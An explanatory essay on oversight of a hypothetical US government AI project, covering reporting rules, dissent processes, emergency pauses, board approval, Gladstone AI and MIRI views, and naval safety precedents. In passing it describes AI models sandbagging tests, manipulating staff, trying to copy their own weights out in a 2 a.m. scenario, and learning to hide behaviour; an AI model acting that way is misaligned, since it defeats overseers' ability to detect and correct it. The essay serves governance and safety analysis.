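Technical teams would report at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever a model showed an ability on a predetermined list or "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a project raised its effective compute a hundredfold, these policies would require six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

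The reporting thresholds would be well below the level at which the project had to stop, to give leaders some warning. Reports would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, the auditors and the risk team.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year it cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency (NSA) could send it on. An automated system then delivered it to every recipient at once. A similar system would stop a project director from holding up a warning, as General Groves held up Szilard's petition. But the NSA would control the route, so it would be safer if messages went out without anyone's approval.

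Automatic reports are useful only if the tests behind them are reliable. Many existing tests measure abilities far below those that could cause a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop "limit evals", which would test, for example, whether a model could guide an amateur through every stage of making and using a bioweapon. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. If the project could not develop reliable tests in time, she would treat that as a reason to pause.

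### Would insiders speak up?

Staff may have safety concerns that no test covers. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a 2013 forum post prompted by Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance, predicted that a government AGI project would probably ignore and suppress internal warnings about "unfriendly" AI, because hierarchies usually do. It proposed that researchers pledge to fight unsafe AGI development, by telling the public if necessary. The author hoped that fear of leaks would slow the project even if nobody leaked, because managers would trust their staff less and have fewer good people to hire.

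Commenters warned that the government could hire people who had not taken the pledge, which would leave the project with fewer staff who cared about safety. They also warned that a leak might persuade the government to work faster and hide the project better.

Leaks also seem to be rare. One commenter noted that about 5 million Americans held security clearances, and guessed that they had leaked for ethical reasons only 10 to 20 times in two decades. Even the higher figure means one leak for every 5 million years of cleared work. At that rate, a project with 5,000 cleared staff would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of a leak in five years. Staff who thought their work might kill everyone would have more reason to leak than most, but a project could not rely on them to do so.

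Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore give dissenters an official process that has to resolve the dispute as well as record it. Her main model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinion. An employee or contractor can use it to challenge an established position, while a separate process covers drafts, as the NRC explains to its staff. Under the current directive from the NRC (2023), the process works like this:

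1. The agency assigns the case to a senior manager, usually the head of an office or region.
2. That manager, the enforcement office and the dissenter help to set up a panel of people who know the subject.
3. The panel reports, and the manager decides and explains why. The goal is to finish within 135 business days.
4. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's executive director or the commissioners, who aim to decide within another 77.

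The process gives a dissenter a reasoned answer from people who understand the question. A manager or programme official can stand in for a dissenter who does not want to appear in person. But the two time limits add up to 212 business days, almost ten months. Senior officials can act immediately if they think a case is urgent, so a dissenter with an urgent warning must first convince them that it is urgent.

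The person who decides may also have an interest in the result. In 2008 an employee objected to how staff were closing a safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. Leeds, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, appointed the three reviewers (*Ad Hoc Review Panel*, 2008), although his office was heavily involved in that work. The 2023 rules reduce this problem by giving the dissenter a part in setting up the panel, but a manager still makes the decision.

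Hastings-Woodhouse would let the project's auditors serve as the panel and would strengthen whistleblower law. Current law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She would protect anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

Stronger whistleblower laws might not protect dissenters from losing their security clearances, as Oppenheimer did. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether the government had good reason to deny a security clearance.

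### Who could stop a training run?

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once by calling a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the instruction without asking anyone else. Senior staff would take turns in this role and avoid talking to the model during their turns, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

The engineer would have to justify the pause to the auditors and the risk team within an hour. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, for example during a crisis with China. The data centre would have no outside connection to carry a shutdown signal, so his order would go through the same designated colleague.

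Toyota uses a similar rule in its factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. The rule is easy to use in a car factory because the company can inspect the fault and restart the line within minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that a saboteur might misuse the rule in an AI project. Staff could instead submit requests that the auditors had to review quickly. But this would be too slow if an AI could become uncontrollable within hours, which she thinks is hard to rule out.

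False alarms would probably take up little training time. If 1,000 engineers each caused one unnecessary hour-long pause every two years, the project would lose 500 hours a year, or less than 6 per cent of its training time. But managers could remove most of the rule's benefit without changing the rule, by promoting the engineers who never paused training.

### Checkpoints and safety cases

Emergency pauses depend on someone noticing a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to stop by default at four checkpoints:

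- before the main training run begins;
- after it ends, but before the further training that shapes the model's behaviour;
- before staff use the model inside the project;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

Before each new step, the technical team would present a safety case to the board, which could approve the step only by a supermajority. The team would have to show that continuing was safe, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch, engineers had to show that launching was dangerous.

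A supermajority rule makes unsafe approvals less likely, but it also blocks more safe models. Suppose a board has five members who judge independently, and each has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model. The chance that at least three approve it is 16 per cent, while the chance that at least four do is only 3 per cent. If each member has an 80 per cent chance of approving a safe model, requiring four votes instead of three raises the chance of blocking it from 6 to 26 per cent. That trade-off is reasonable if a wrong approval could kill everyone and a wrong refusal delays a safe model by a few months.

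Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed her rules strictly would have to wait for the science to improve. She accepts this, but the government funding the project might not. The pressure to relax the rules would be greatest after the board had refused the same model several times and nothing had visibly gone wrong.

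### A board the president could fire

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal power to forbid the training of larger models and the internal use of new ones. Board members would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and staff. They would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has much less power over the weapons factories because it can only make recommendations. The NRC, whose commissioners make binding rules, is a closer precedent.

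She would copy the way both bodies get their members. The president nominates five people, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The appointments would be harder to judge than those in nuclear safety, because researchers disagree about who counts as an expert on catastrophic AI risk. A president who wanted approvals could find well-qualified scientists who thought the danger was small.

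A Supreme Court ruling weakened her plan nine months after she published it. On 29 June 2026, the Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The decision overturned a 90-year-old precedent, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes the remaining exception, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A board that only gave advice might qualify, but one that could forbid a government training run almost certainly would not. Congress can therefore probably make the board independent of the president or give it the power to stop the project, but not both.

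Commissioners risk dismissal by the president. Trump removed both Democrats from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, leaving two Republicans, and dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that June.

Requiring four board members to approve a training run would still give some protection, because an empty board could not approve anything and the president would normally need the Senate's consent to fill the seats with allies. If the board only had the power to veto runs, the president could get his way by emptying it. The law would have to require four votes rather than four-fifths of the sitting members, or one remaining loyalist could approve a run alone. Congress could also forbid the project to spend money on any large run without those votes. A president might break that law too, but the officials who signed the payments would risk prosecution.

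### One alarming test result

Suppose that at 2 a.m. an engineer sees that a model in training has tried to copy its weights to another machine. This ability is on the reporting list, so an urgent message goes to the president, the board, the auditors and the risk team. The State Department practises delivering CRITIC messages in under ten minutes. The engineer also calls the designated colleague, who stops the run at 2:10.

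The pause covers the training run. Earlier versions of the model may already be in use for research elsewhere in the project, and they keep running unless the emergency plan covers them too.

By 3 a.m. the engineer has sent a justification to the auditors and the risk team. They find that a badly configured test environment made the copying easier. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a quick correction, such as fixing the setting and restarting, may teach a model to hide its behaviour. The teams decide that the threat is credible, and the board takes over the case at 7 a.m.

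At noon a White House adviser says that China is four months behind and that the project cannot pause for long. The geopolitics division, which is separate from the teams building the AI, checks the claim, because people who want to continue have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, if the board expects a long pause, the government would tell China, show it evidence of the danger if possible, and begin treaty talks. The president would have to agree to share a secret test result with a rival.

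On Friday the developers say they have solved the problem and ask to resume the run. They can show that the model no longer tries to copy itself, but they can't explain why it did. Three of the five board members vote to continue, but resuming requires four votes, so the run stays off.

On Monday the president dismisses the two members who voted no. He still lacks a fourth vote, so he has to ask the Senate for new members, wait, or order the staff to restart the run illegally. Courts and voters cannot react to an order they do not know about. Hastings-Woodhouse's list of people who receive reports includes nobody in Congress. Adding the eight congressional leaders who already receive briefings on the most secret intelligence operations would reduce secrecy only slightly and give someone outside the executive branch a reason to ask questions.

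### Five checks and one appointing office

The other features Hastings-Woodhouse describes would support the board, but most of the people involved would also work for the executive branch. The table shows how each feature does on three tests.

| Feature | Who chooses the people | Who could override it | What secrecy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Project managers | Managers who narrow the list of reportable abilities | A dissenter can lose access to the evidence |
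| Emergency pauses | Project managers | A colleague who delays, or a president who orders a restart | Outsiders do not learn of the pause or how it ended |
| Board | The president, with the Senate | The president, by dismissing members | Members depend on the project for evidence |
| Audit and risk teams | The president or the project's leaders | The same people | Few qualified auditors have clearances |
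| Verification programme | A national laboratory | Officials who cut its budget | Little, because the work can be fairly open |
| Geopolitics division | The Defense Department | A president who ignores its advice | Outsiders cannot check its claims about rivals |
| Plan for automated research | The safety teams, with the board's approval | Managers short of time | Outside scientists cannot test the limits |

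Hastings-Woodhouse suggests creating a special inspector general for the project. The inspectors general who audit federal agencies are vulnerable to political interference, and the project's auditors would be too. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The Defense Secretary can also block some audits by his department's inspector general on national security grounds.

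Secrecy would affect the verification programme least. The programme would develop chips that block forbidden computations and ways to detect hidden data centres. Rivals can share such work, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988 when they jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions.

The plan for automated research could fail even if nobody tried to weaken it. If AI made research 30 times faster, a project with 50 full-time reviewers might need 1,500 to examine the work as closely. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore put a hard limit on the speed-up.

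Adding more checks helps much less if they share a master. Suppose that a dangerous model has to get past five checks, and that each misses the danger one time in ten. If the checks are independent, all five fail once in 100,000 cases, because 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. Now suppose that one office appoints all five, that it has a 5 per cent chance of capture, and that a captured office makes every check fail. The chance that all five fail is then:

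0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05

That is a risk of 1 in 20, about 5,000 times the original, and almost all of it comes from the chance of capture. A sixth check appointed by the same office would make almost no difference. But if a second office, with an independent 5 per cent chance of capture, appointed two of the five checks, the risk would fall to about 1 in 330. If five separate offices appointed one each, it would be about 1 in 15,600.

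In the United States it is hard to find a second office with real power over the project. The comptroller general, who runs Congress's audit office, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that because Congress can remove him, he cannot carry out executive functions. He could inspect the project and warn Congress, but he probably could not stop a training run.

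### Gladstone's faster version and MIRI's doubts

Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, reached some of the same conclusions in *America's Superintelligence Project*, for which it interviewed more than 100 specialists. It wants overseers to talk directly and constantly to the researchers, because it heard that some laboratories used their policy teams to filter what the government learned. It also recommends an ombudsman for AI control, reporting directly to the project's leaders. Under its proposal, nobody could use a sufficiently persuasive model alone. Gladstone compares these controls to the nuclear chain of command and suggests that codes and keys might protect the instructions staff give to a dangerous model.

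Gladstone puts more weight on speed than Hastings-Woodhouse does. It proposes that the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control jointly approve major training runs, in a way that is "balanced and fast". It doesn't say how many must agree. If each had a veto, the leader responsible for control could stop a dangerous run, but if two out of three were enough, the other two could overrule that leader. Hastings-Woodhouse avoids this by keeping strategy out of the safety decision as far as possible, although she admits that fear of a rival might still influence board members.

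The two plans also treat Congress and China differently. Gladstone recommends funding that does not expire each year, so that a budget dispute could not freeze the project. This would help engineers plan, but it would weaken Congress's control over spending, which is one of the few checks that a president cannot remove. Gladstone also reports that no national security professional it interviewed took cooperation with China seriously, while Hastings-Woodhouse would tell China about a long pause and seek a treaty.

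Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubt that good rules would make such a project safe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they rate its risk of misuse as low, because the government would control access, but its risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high. They prefer an international halt, but they also list research questions whose answers might make a national project less dangerous.

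One question is how the project could recognise that its whole strategy was too dangerous. Barnett and Scher suggest learning from easier problems. For example, if developers cannot stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, they will probably also fail to give it more complicated safety properties. Staff could also give models fake opportunities to misbehave, train misaligned models to see whether the safety methods detect them, and rehearse emergencies and whistleblower complaints.

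Even if the danger were recognised, it would still be unclear who could change the project's purpose. Barnett and Scher point out that its leaders might have to give up power. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could halt a model but could not decide what the country should do next, so the project might keep its staff, budget and goal even after repeated refusals. Congress could decide the next step in advance, for example with a law that moves the project's money to alignment and verification research if the board refuses the same checkpoint for a year.

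Barnett and Scher also ask whether the project could aim for a specific strategic capability instead of a general superintelligence. A narrower system might be easier to control, and the board would have a clearer idea of what it was approving.

### What made submarines safer

The US Navy has built powerful, secret machines with a very good safety record. Naval Reactors, the office that Admiral Hyman Rickover founded in the late 1940s, oversees the navy's nuclear reactors from design to disposal. Its director serves for eight years, probably long enough to face the consequences of his decisions, and answers to both the navy and the Energy Department. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia contrasted NASA with Naval Reactors, which insisted on hearing minority opinions. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to look for its faults. The office had also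 trained more than 5,000 people in the lessons of the earlier Challenger disaster.

Naval Reactors counts more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but a true rate as high as about 1 accident per 2,300 reactor-years would still be plausible given that record. The NRC's standard for a large core meltdown, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, is less than 1 in 10,000 years. Showing that from experience alone would take about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, so engineers also rely on physics and on tests of pumps, pipes and fuel. They know how hot a core can safely get and can calculate what happens if a pump stops.

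SUBSAFE, the navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight and able to surface, began after USS *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 men aboard. The navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat since 1915. It has lost only one since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

The programme accepts only "objective quality evidence", meaning a record of a test or measurement, not just an expert's opinion. As the safety engineer Nancy Leveson described in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), it divides authority among three parties, none of which can approve a submarine alone. A programme manager controls cost and schedule but can choose only among options that a separate technical authority considers acceptable, and a third group checks the evidence.

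An AI project could copy the navy's long terms, insistence on dissent and separation of safety from schedule, but not its engineering standard, because alignment has no equivalent of a weld known to hold at a given pressure. The navy, like NASA, could also learn from an accident and try again, which might be impossible after a failure with superintelligence.

A SUBSAFE for AI could still cover the measurable parts of the work. Inspectors could count every copy of the weights, confirm that a data centre has no outside connection, and time its shutdown. They could then certify that the project had met its containment standard, without claiming that the model was aligned. This would be most useful for models that are dangerous but not yet clever enough to defeat the containment.

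Even measurements depend on the people who record them. From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel, many of them for navy submarines. No submarine is known to have failed because of the fraud. Inspectors missed it all that time, until a colleague training to replace her noticed suspicious results.
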